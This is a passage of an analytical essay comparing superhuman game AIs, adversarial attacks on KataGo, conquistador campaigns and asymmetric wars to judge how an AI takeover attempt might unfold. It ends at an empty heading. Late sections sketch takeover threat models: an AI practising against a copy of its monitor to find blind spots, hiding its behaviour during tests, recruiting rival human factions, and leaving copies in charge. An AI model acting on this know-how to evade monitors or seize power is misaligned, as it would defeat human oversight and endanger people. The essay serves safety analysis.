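Its successor, Pluribus, played six-player poker. In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the players take turns in each seat, but Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that this guarantee disappears with more than two. In their example, several people each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so players who each pick one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

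Pluribus still won at six-player poker, by 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands over 10,000 hands, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold'em*. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that its five opponents came from a group of 15 professionals who had each won at least $1 million in tournaments. Computing its blueprint strategy would have cost about $144. So a program can beat several strong opponents without any theoretical guarantee. However, the rules of poker forbid players to team up against one player, and people facing a hostile AI would be free to do so.

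Raw winnings over 10,000 hands are a poor measure of an edge as small as Pluribus's, so researchers have developed ways to remove some of the luck. One of them, AIVAT, estimates a player's expected winnings without the luck of the cards. Provost and colleagues write that it cuts the standard deviation to a third, so a test needs only about a tenth as many hands.

GTO Wizard AI is the strongest poker program its developers know of. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per hundred hands over 150,000 hands. It has also beaten general-purpose language models. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per hundred hands, about twice as much as a player who folds every hand. GPT-5.3, the best model in the March 2026 test, lost 16 and misread its own cards about 2 per cent of the time.

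Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave newer models written advice from expert players, chosen to suit each situation. This cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands to 5.7. The models already knew a lot about poker strategy but often applied the wrong principle to a given hand. An AI that is very capable on average may still lose to a specialist, and fairly little guidance can close much of the gap.

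### Backgammon

In backgammon both players can see everything, and the luck comes from dice. The First Internet Backgammon Server, an early online site, rated its players with a formula that depends on the length of the match. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected chance of winning a match to n points of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D√n/2000)).

The formula predicts that a player rated 1800 would beat one rated 1500 in about 59 per cent of single games, 71 per cent of matches to 7 points and 85 per cent of matches to 25. It uses the square root of the match length because, as in poker, the better player's edge builds up faster than luck does. Real results may differ somewhat from these predictions.

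Gilbert and Wells describe another way to compare games, by lining up players so that each would beat the next at least 60 per cent of the time. Such a line might contain 10 to 15 people for chess but only two or three for the dice game Yahtzee, so even a perfect Yahtzee player would probably be only a modest favourite against a good one. Poker is unusual in that single hands are mostly luck, yet nobody has reached the limit of skill.

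### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. The methods that worked for poker need too much computation when this much information is hidden.

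DeepMind's program DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in April 2022. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most players had left the site by then and that DeepNash's opponents were far from the top level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

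Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom one veteran calls the best player ever. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85 per cent. Niemeijer knew it wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned a bonus for every win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

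A good Stratego player has to play partly at random, because predictable moves would reveal which piece is which. Some gambles then fail, so competent players beat top players more often than in chess. In Barrage Stratego, a variant with only eight pieces a side, players have to take more risks and single games depend more on luck. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game Barrage series against three leading players, but lost 64 of the 200 games. It scored 67 per cent in the last series, against Niemeijer.

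By the Elo formula, Stockfish at a rating of 3700 would score about 99 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Some of the difference between that score and Ataraxos's results in Stratego must come from luck and hidden information, but Ataraxos's lead over the best humans may also be smaller than Stockfish's. The two Stratego results are easier to compare with each other because Niemeijer was the opponent in both. He scored 15 per cent in the full game and 33 per cent in Barrage.

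Ataraxos seemed "preternaturally lucky" to the players who faced it, because it always had the right pieces in the right places and its gambles kept working. Some of this apparent luck was probably skill. A player who judges hidden information better will choose gambles that succeed more often, and an opponent who can't see the reasoning will notice only the good luck.

Ataraxos can also go wrong because its search assumes that both sides will play as its own network would. A penalty normally keeps its final choice of move close to what the network suggests. When the developers removed the penalty, its rating fell by nearly 500 points, to well below its rating with no search at all. The search had found moves that worked only against an opponent that played like Ataraxos.

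### Real-time games and speed of action

In early 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. A common complaint was that AlphaStar could win just by acting faster than people. One of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, then won a live game against a version that had to move its view around the map as people do. Komincz sent repeated small raids, and AlphaStar kept pulling its army back to deal with them. Later that year a version with stricter limits on how fast it could act reached the game's top league but still lost some games to strong players.

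More recently, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a simpler strategy game that keeps speed equal by letting each player act once every half-second. The players start at random places on a map, see only their own territory and the squares next to it, and try to capture each other's base.

Over two months the agent won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games and came first in every weekly ranking. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time, and won 32 and lost 18 against another top player. People rated well below the top still beat it in about one game in nine, which would almost never happen against a chess engine. But a player who wins 74 per cent of single games, as the agent did against Mithraaaa, would win about 92 per cent of best-of-seven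 matches.

The agent can't act faster than its opponents, so its advantage must come from choosing better actions. Part of that advantage seems to come from having a better idea of what is hidden. Straka and colleagues found that activity in one part of the agent's network tracks where the enemy base is likely to be. After the two sides had met, but before the agent had seen the base, this activity pointed to the right area of the map on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. Even when the rules hide information from both players equally, the more capable player may find it easier to work out.

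These results show that limiting a machine to human speed doesn't remove its advantage, but they don't measure how much larger that advantage would be if the machine could act faster, as an AI attacking computer networks could.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that most amateurs can beat but that beats KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games.

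The attacker trained on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, much as Leela's odds bots use a model of human mistakes. It didn't see the network's weights, but it could check what the network would suggest in any position. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

An earlier attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it. They trained a new attacker against the repaired version, and it exploited a more serious flaw.

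In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring and wins the game.

KataGo does better against the attacker when it searches more positions before each move. But when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

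Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would beat practically anyone, human or machine. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best players, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo two games to one in 2026.

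The attacker also won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, although it had not trained against either program. Human players who understood the attacker's method did much better. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists six superhuman programs that are vulnerable to it.

### Why strength on average leaves blind spots

KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Ring-shaped groups are rare in those games, so it had few chances to learn how to judge them, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond the Board* explains. A contributor to *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* is more than 70 per cent confident that the network counts the empty points around a group using a shortcut that works in over 99.9 per cent of cases. Training would then put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method.

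Suppose a program misjudges a type of position that comes up in one game in 10,000. Fixing the mistake could raise its overall win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in a tournament. But if an opponent can bring about that position in nine games out of ten, the program may lose that often. Its average result against ordinary opponents is therefore very weak evidence of how it will do against this one.

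In theory, ideal self-play would reach a strategy with no such weaknesses in a two-player zero-sum game. Wang and colleagues' results show that real training can produce superhuman play long before it reaches that strategy.

Stockfish has a blind spot too, since it can evaluate a position as winning when the opponent has a fortress that holds a draw. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example that a beginner could judge correctly, and notes that Leela does no better.

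A commenter replies that fortresses are rare and that Stockfish's developers have had little reason to deal with them. The developers accept a change only after it passes a long series of test games, and fortress detection has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks a slightly weaker version that handled fortresses properly would be fairly easy to build.

Fortresses hurt Stockfish much less than rings hurt KataGo. An opponent must first survive long enough to build a fortress, which few people can do from an equal start, and then gets only a draw. KataGo's opponent can set up a ring in nearly every game and win. The danger of a blind spot depends on how easily an opponent can create the position that exposes it and how much it hurts the result, as well as how often it comes up by chance.

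### Attempts to close the gap

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings on the board. By May 2023 the original attack hardly ever worked. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo by using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every earlier attacker, but the final attacker and another trained separately could still beat it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use, but the transformer was also vulnerable to rings.

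*Beyond the Board* reports how one of the new attackers fared when KataGo searched more deeply:

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |

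All these versions play at a superhuman level. Each attacker had a different amount of training, so the rows don't form a trend, but they show that KataGo became harder to beat than in 2022, when an attacker won 72 per cent of games against a far deeper search. Every attacker still needed much less computing than the defence. The separate attacker in the last row used under 5 per cent as much as the version of KataGo it beat.

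Tseng and colleagues also found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones needlessly, predicting that it can capture one back even though the rule against repeating a position forbids it. An attacker that exploited this flaw won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more hopeful result, a network that combines both types of design and recognises ring patterns better than the usual kind. But recognising known patterns is an easier test than facing a newly trained attacker, and KataGo had also learned to handle the known attacks before new ones succeeded.

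Each repair seems to cover little beyond the examples in the training data. A person who has seen one ring can deal with a bigger one or one in a different corner, but these were partly new problems for KataGo even after it had been trained on thousands of examples.

### What an attacker needs

Chance and hidden information let the best humans take between 15 and 45 per cent of the points from the Stratego and generals.io programs. In a longer match, the stronger player would recover most of the points it lost to bad luck. Targeted attack did far more damage, making KataGo lose 97 per cent of games it would otherwise have been nearly certain to win. A longer match wouldn't have helped KataGo, because the attacker could use the same trick every time.

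Such a flaw can be hard to find. People played against KataGo and studied it for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited its weakness with rings. Wang and colleagues found it because they could run a copy, check what it would play in any position, and play and lose as many practice games as they liked against a version that never changed. Once the method was known, other people could use it with only the game records.

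Niemeijer had much less access to his opponent, with only 20 games against Ataraxos and no copy to query, so his failure to find a reliable exploit doesn't mean there isn't one. The professionals who played Libratus had thousands of hands to look for weaknesses, but Libratus kept fixing them.

The developers of a misaligned AI would have better access than the Go attackers did, since they could inspect the network directly as well as test copies of it. But a misaligned AI might hide its usual behaviour when it suspected a test, whereas a Go program always tries to win. Go also gives a clear result after every game, while success is much harder to define against an AI attempting a takeover. If the AI escaped and kept learning, its developers might no longer be able to exploit a flaw they had found in the old version. They might also have only one chance to try.

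An AI could look for flaws in its monitors in the same way. Many plans for controlling AI rely on weaker systems to monitor stronger ones, and the weaker systems probably have blind spots too. If an AI obtained a copy of its monitor, it could practise against the copy in private until it found something the monitor always missed.

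## Whether the stronger side wins in war and conquest

War is a closer comparison for an attempted AI takeover than the games discussed so far, because people in a war can recruit from the other side or quit when fighting is no longer worth it. These possibilities also make the outcomes of wars harder to interpret. Historians also can't replay a campaign with one side slightly weaker, as chess players can by removing a rook, so it is hard to separate skill from resources.

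### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* offers three counterexamples from the early 1500s to the assumption that an AI starting in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need godlike powers to overcome the rest of the world. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

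The conquistadors had better weapons than most of their opponents, but not unbeatable ones. By Kokotajlo's account, their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many of the Spaniards in Mexico replaced their metal armour with Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

Kokotajlo thinks conquerors win largely through diplomacy. A conqueror persuades people to obey by offering a better "Schelling point" (a choice people settle on because each expects the others to) than rival rulers do. The conqueror doesn't have to beat every rival at once, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

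Kokotajlo would have guessed from a list of the conquerors' assets that they could beat a force ten times their size, but he reckons that the empires they defeated were about 10,000 times bigger. That figure seems to compare a few hundred soldiers with whole populations, and it leaves out the allies who did most of the fighting. A commenter suggests thinking of conquest as spreading like an epidemic. If 500 fighters doubled their numbers with each new alliance, they would have 64,000 after seven. An empire ten times larger would require only three or four more doublings, so the size of the target matters much less once a small force can reliably turn victories into allies.

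### How Cortés took Tenochtitlan

Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors, 16 horses and a few cannon. After he won a battle on the Gulf coast, the local Maya gave him a group of enslaved women. One of them, Malintzin, spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the main language of the Aztec empire. A Spaniard who had survived a shipwreck years earlier also spoke Maya, so Cortés could negotiate through the two of them.

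Cortés won over the Totonacs, who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, and marched inland. In September he fought the Tlaxcalans, an independent people whom the Aztecs had long tried to subdue. They could probably have destroyed his force if they had kept attacking, but after a few weeks they made an alliance with him instead. On 8 November he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with a few thousand Tlaxcalan soldiers, and soon took the emperor Moctezuma hostage.

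The following spring, Pánfilo de Narváez landed with at least 900 Spaniards and orders to arrest Cortés. Cortés marched to the coast with about 250 men, bribed some of Narváez's followers, attacked at night and took over most of the army. While he was away, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled on the night of 30 June 1520, losing several hundred Spaniards and probably more than a thousand Tlaxcalans.

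The Tlaxcalans took in the survivors. Over the next eleven months, Cortés recruited more allies, gained men and horses from newly arrived ships, and built 13 small warships for the lake around the capital. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan that autumn and killed Moctezuma's successor. The siege began in May 1521, and the city fell on 13 August. By then Cortés had about 900 Spaniards, and Kokotajlo says local allies made up 98 per cent of the army, which would mean a total of about 45,000.

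The fight with Narváez comes closest to a test of skill alone. Both sides had the same kinds of weapons, neither benefited from disease, and Narváez had more than three times as many men. But Cortés also had Aztec gold to offer as bribes. In the conquest as a whole, skill is harder to separate from the effects of horses, steel, smallpox and allied armies.

### How much disease explains

The most common objection is that disease defeated these empires. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox or measles, and epidemics eventually killed most of the population.

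Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and captured its ruler months before smallpox reached the city, so the disease can't explain his early success. But he had lost the city by the time smallpox arrived, and the epidemic may have been essential to his retaking it. In Peru, an epidemic, possibly smallpox, had probably killed the emperor and his heir before Pizarro began his conquest. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war. Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the winner, Atahualpa, at a meeting in November 1532.

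Kokotajlo reckons that even if disease and civil war had removed 90 per cent of an empire's strength, the conquerors would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times their size. But a society that suddenly loses a large share of its people also loses commanders, harvests and any confidence that others will follow orders, so its ability to resist could fall much further than its population.

Disease didn't help Albuquerque, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. He still took Goa in 1510 and, with about 1,200 men, Malacca in 1511. Both were ports that his ships could bombard and resupply, and he didn't conquer the large states inland. In Africa, where disease mostly killed the invaders, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late 19th century. Modest advantages in ships, weapons and experience could therefore win coastal cities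 without an epidemic, but they probably weren't enough to bring down whole empires suddenly.

### Allies with their own aims

Commenters under Kokotajlo's talk point out that the Indigenous peoples of Mexico were never a single side. Many were hostile to one another and looked for allies against the strongest power nearby. The Tlaxcalans could reasonably see the Spaniards as useful allies in their own war against the Aztecs. After the conquest, the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status. The Spaniards at first ruled much of Mexico through existing local elites, tribute and labour duties, and took far longer to establish direct control than to complete the conquest.

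Cortés was much less outnumbered than his 500 soldiers suggest if we count those allies among his resources from the start, but his capability explains more of the result if we count them as something he won. Both views are partly right, because he didn't create the hatred between Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan, but he noticed it, used it and kept the alliance together after a disastrous defeat. Kokotajlo observes that Pizarro and Albuquerque also fought with local forces, so finding such allies was not luck unique to Cortés.

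The Spaniards may also have understood the situation better than their opponents. The geographer Jared Diamond argued that they succeeded partly by doing things outside their opponents' experience, such as inviting an emperor to a meeting and kidnapping him. He thought writing helped by spreading knowledge of such tricks. A commenter doubts this because Pizarro was illiterate, and the Aztecs had writing but still lost their emperor in the same way. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards understood more because they had dealt with more foreign peoples and had much more practice at first contact.

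### Narrow escapes and expeditions that failed

Cortés nearly lost everything several times. If he had an even chance of surviving each of three crises (the war with Tlaxcala, the arrival of Narváez and the flight from Tenochtitlan), his chance of surviving all three was one in eight. Nobody knows the true odds, but he could have won even if his plan would usually have failed.

When someone asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pizarro and Cortés nearly did too. Other expeditions lost to the people they attacked:

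| Expedition | Spaniards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | About 110 | Maya warriors killed about half, and Córdoba died of his wounds |
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first | Conquered the Aztec empire |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | About 200 | Calusa warriors drove them off, and Ponce de León died of a wound |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 went inland | Four reached Mexico, eight years later |
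| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–33 | 168 at first | Captured the emperor and took the Inca capital |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | More than 600 | About half died, including de Soto, without any lasting conquest |

The expeditions that failed had much the same weapons as those that succeeded. Hernando de Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru, so he knew how a small force could capture an emperor, but his own expedition found no empire like the Inca one, where seizing a single ruler could paralyse millions of people. Albuquerque also failed when he attacked Aden in 1513.

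These expeditions are well known, so they aren't a fair sample either. A fair sample would cover every armed expedition that Spain and Portugal sent into unfamiliar territory over a fixed period, including those that turned back. Historians would record each expedition's size, opponents, allies and exposure to disease before comparing results, and would separate expeditions that lost from those that found nothing to conquer. The success rate would probably be far lower than the two famous cases suggest, and most successes would probably be against centralised states with discontented subjects or neighbours.

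Kokotajlo notes that the Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca empires, so the Spaniards conquered every empire of that size they found there. That record is impressive, but two independent attempts with an even chance each would both succeed one time in four. These attempts also weren't independent, since Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

### Two hundred unequal wars

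Data on modern wars avoid picking only the famous victories. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied 200 wars fought between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was much stronger. He measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces. A war qualified if

(P₁ × F₁) / 2 ≥ 5 × (P₂ × F₂),

where P is population, F is the size of the armed forces, and side 1 is the stronger. Halving the stronger side's total allows for its commitments elsewhere.

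The threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because it multiplies two advantages. A country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent would meet it.

The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of these wars. Its share fell from 88.2 per cent in the first half of the 19th century to 48.8 per cent in the second half of the 20th. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, as he explains in an article also called *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). This method makes the stronger side's record look somewhat worse.

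These figures show how the chance of winning, p(c, r), changes with resources r, but they do not measure capability c. A weaker side may have won because of better commanders, but also because of difficult terrain, foreign weapons or an opponent that lost interest.

Loss of interest was especially important in the Vietnam War. By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as strong as North Vietnam. He writes that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, but the United States withdrew four years later. He also discusses an earlier theory by the political scientist Andrew Mack, who argued that weak states often win because they are fighting for survival while their opponents are not.

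That advantage in motivation might not protect people against an AI. If both sides expected defeat to destroy them, neither would give up. Before people recognised the danger, the AI could even be more motivated than they were, because it would be preparing for a struggle that they didn't know had begun.

### Whether the weaker side can choose a better strategy

Arreguín-Toft thinks strategy is the best predictor of who wins an unequal war. A side takes a direct approach when it tries to destroy or stop the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect approach when it tries to break the enemy's will. The weaker side can do the latter through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, such as systematic attacks on civilians. When both sides use the same approach, the stronger side should win because it has more resources. When their approaches differ, the weaker side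 can avoid the enemy's strength and draw out the war.

The stronger side won 76.8 per cent of 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach, but 36.4 per cent of 22 in which their approaches differed. Adrien Schu reports these figures in a critical note on the book *How the Weak Win Wars*, which the French Ministry of Defence published in 2013. Wars with opposing approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

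The two sides took opposing approaches in only 22 wars, so the stronger side's true chance of winning such a war could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 57 per cent. Souva (2007), reviewing *How the Weak Win Wars*, adds that countries don't choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, leaders and political systems influence the choice and may also affect the result in other ways. For example, a country with mountains to hide in is more likely to fight a guerrilla war and is also harder to conquer.

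Opposing approaches became more common as stronger sides lost more often:

| Period | Stronger side won | Wars with opposing approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–1999 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The right-hand column comes from the article, which covers slightly fewer wars. Given the stronger side's win rate in each kind of war, a rise in the share of wars fought with opposing approaches from 5.9 to 22.2 per cent would lower its overall win rate by about 7 percentage points. The rate actually fell by 39 points, so something else must explain most of the fall. Schu also shows that even when both sides used the same approach, weaker sides' share of victories rose from 7 per cent in 1800–1849 to 32 per cent in 1950–2003. He also points to the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where the Soviets answered guerrilla warfare with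 barbarism, as the theory recommends, and still withdrew without winning.

Despite the weaker evidence for the theory, its practical point still stands: a weak side does badly if it accepts the kind of contest its opponent prefers. For people facing a more capable AI, that would mean cutting off its electricity, if they still could, rather than trying to outwit it.

### How an army uses what it has

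In *Military Power* (2004), the military analyst Stephen Biddle tried to explain who wins conventional land battles. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted earlier theories into three groups. They explain victory by numbers, technology, or force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses what it has.

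Biddle argues that how armies use their forces has been pivotal since about 1900, because modern firepower destroys troops who mass in the open. Armies can survive by spreading out, using cover, and firing to keep the enemy's heads down while small units move. They also need reserves and defences in depth. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. An army that uses them suffers much less from an opponent's better weapons, while a larger army that doesn't may lose its soldiers before its numbers can have any effect.

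Biddle accepts that numbers and technology can sometimes overwhelm better use of forces, so Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006) calls it "not quite accurate" to summarise his argument as proof that skill beats numbers and equipment. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the American-led coalition's technology would probably have won however each side used its troops. *Military Power* (2005), an academic review of the book, says force employment matters as much as the size of armies and the sophistication of their weapons. Force employment multiplies resources, so a large enough shortage of them can still be decisive.

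A side with more resources can still lose if it cannot bring them to the fight. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) examines a common index of national power that combines military spending and personnel with population, energy use, and iron and steel production. On this index, Russia was more than twice as strong as Japan when they went to war in 1904, but Japan won. Japan fought close to home with better forces, while Russia had to supply its army across Siberia by rail. The paper also discusses the American war in Afghanistan, where the Taliban survived because competing strategic concerns kept the United States from destroying them in Pakistan.

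Humanity's armies and factories would likewise be a poor measure of its strength against an AI if nobody knew which computers the AI was running on.

Biddle's theory concerns armies fighting for territory, while many of Arreguín-Toft's wars involved rebels or colonial conquest, so their findings don't conflict. Together they suggest that the side with far more resources usually wins but can't rely on doing so, and that how each side uses its resources can matter a great deal. Neither Biddle nor Arreguín-Toft measures general intelligence, and an army may fail to adopt the modern system for political reasons even when its officers fully understand it.

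### What would carry over to an AI

Rival companies and governments could repeat the Tlaxcalans' choice by accepting an AI's help against an opponent they feared more. Each might make a sensible decision given what it knew and still leave the AI much stronger than any of them.

Unequal knowledge might favour an AI even more than it favoured the Spaniards. Cortés relied on two interpreters in a country he knew almost nothing about, whereas an AI could start with every major language and a vast written record of human behaviour. But developers can examine a contained copy of an AI before it attempts a takeover, an advantage the Aztecs did not have against Cortés.

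Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover would mostly not be military. If it were, he expects that improvements to familiar weapons, such as a rifle that fires only when it calculates that the bullet will hit, could matter greatly. The Spanish experience supports him by showing that small advantages in equipment can have large effects, but the expeditions to Florida show that such advantages don't always lead to conquest.

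The largest difference between Cortés's conquest and an AI takeover attempt is the gap in capability. Cortés was unusually able, but he did not exceed his opponents in intelligence as a superintelligence would exceed people. His victory shows that a small force can win with modest advantages and favourable conditions. We can't infer from his success, or from the failures of similar expeditions, how often a vastly more capable side would win from an equally poor start.

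Cortés also had a home that his enemies couldn't reach, and ships kept bringing him men, horses and gunpowder. After his worst defeat, he had almost a year to recover. An AI that still depended on its opponents' computers and electricity might not get the chance to recover from a defeat.

An AI would, however, escape some limits that every human conqueror has faced. When Cortés left Tenochtitlan, he had to put Alvarado in charge, which led to an uprising that nearly destroyed Cortés. An AI could have left a copy of itself in charge. A commenter under Kokotajlo's talk estimates that large premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongols ruled about 110 million, then split in a war of succession within a generation. Copies of an AI could exchange messages in seconds and wouldn't need an heir, though they might still come into conflict if their goals diverged.

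## How the speed of AI progress changes the contest

Cortés was about as capable when he took Tenochtitlan as when he sailed from Cuba. An AI could become much more capable during a struggle, and so could the AI systems opposing it. How much luck matters therefore depends partly on how fast AI is improving.

### From months to rating points

Suppose a misaligned AI is three months ahead of the AI systems that people use to defend themselves, and both sides improve at the same rate. The gap in time never changes, but its value depends on that rate. If both sides gain g Elo points a month, a lead of L months is worth gL points, which the Elo formula converts into an expected score:

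| Points gained per month | Value of a three-month lead | Expected score | Lead needed to score 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 points | 61% | 15.3 months |
| 100 | 300 points | 85% | 3.8 months |
| 400 | 1,200 points | 99.9% | 1.0 months |

If AI improves by 25 rating points a month, luck can easily decide a single game, but at 400 points a month, the side that is behind scores about one point per thousand games. The formula assumes equal resources and fixed rules. Neither would hold in a struggle for control of the world, so the figures show the direction of the effect and are not a forecast.

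If progress speeds up, the same three-month lead can grow from a slight advantage into a nearly decisive one. Suppose the monthly gain starts at 25 points and doubles every three months. The lead is worth 75 points at the end of the first three months, then 150, 300 and 600 points at three-month intervals. Over those nine months, the leader's expected score rises from 61 to 97 per cent.

Faster progress also shortens the period in which luck could decide the outcome. An AI that gains 25 points a month on opponents who don't improve needs about 31 months to raise its expected score from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. At 100 points a month it needs less than eight months, and at 400 less than two.

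Luck still matters when progress is fast, but more of it comes before the contest, by helping to decide who is ahead. A failed training run or a late shipment of chips might delay a developer by two weeks. That delay would turn an even match into one of about 52 to 48 if progress ran at 25 points a month, and about 74 to 26 if it ran at 400.

### Fewer chances to correct mistakes

People find many flaws in AI systems by using them, noticing something odd and working out the cause. Suppose each monthly review has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular dangerous flaw. Reviewers would miss it about 0.5 per cent of the time if they had two years before it could do serious harm, but 64 per cent of the time if they had only two months. AI tools could make each review better or quicker, but a fast series of new models would also bring new flaws.

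A fast rise in capability helps the defenders in one way, by leaving an AI less time to gather resources. In p(c, r), capability c could grow enormously within months while resources r hardly changed, because power stations and chip factories take years to build. A slower rise gives people more time to learn, but it also gives an AI more time to earn money, spread copies of itself and become indispensable.

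### What could hold power below intelligence

How long resources would lag depends on how well an AI could work around physical limits. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, starts with a reason to expect large gains from intelligence. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Big projects have many layers of planning, so small differences in ability can multiply.

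The slowest steps in AI development limit how much a superintelligent AI could speed it up. The essay leaves open whether such an AI would be three times as productive as people at this work or a thousand times. Three is plausible if each advance depends on a lot of routine work and new data, and a thousand if people keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in data they already have. According to the essay, even a million Einsteins would spend much of their time waiting for experiments, so the transition will probably take years, if not decades.

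Four bottlenecks could keep an AI's power below its intelligence:

- **Experiments.** Cells take time to grow, and training a leading AI model takes time and a great many expensive chips.
- **Manufacturing.** A brilliant design for a robot does nothing until a factory builds the robot.
- **Energy.** Data centres need electricity, which comes from power stations that people run.
- **Human cooperation.** Someone has to sign the contract, approve the trial or unlock the door.

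Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed limits of this kind in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how much extra intelligence adds, much as economists ask how much output an extra worker adds when the land and machinery stay the same. He expects the marginal returns to intelligence to be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks intelligence can eventually find ways around all of these except the laws of physics. He predicted that AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which is roughly a tenfold gain and far less than the gain in thinking speed.

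These limits might slow a takeover much less than they slow medicine. A new drug has to go through trials on patients, but an AI can break into a bank's computers without trials or approval. The limits matter more after a takeover. An AI that got rid of people before it could run power stations and replace worn-out chips would soon stop running. It could wait until robots did that work, but people would then have longer to discover what it intended.

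### Whether AI can speed up its own development

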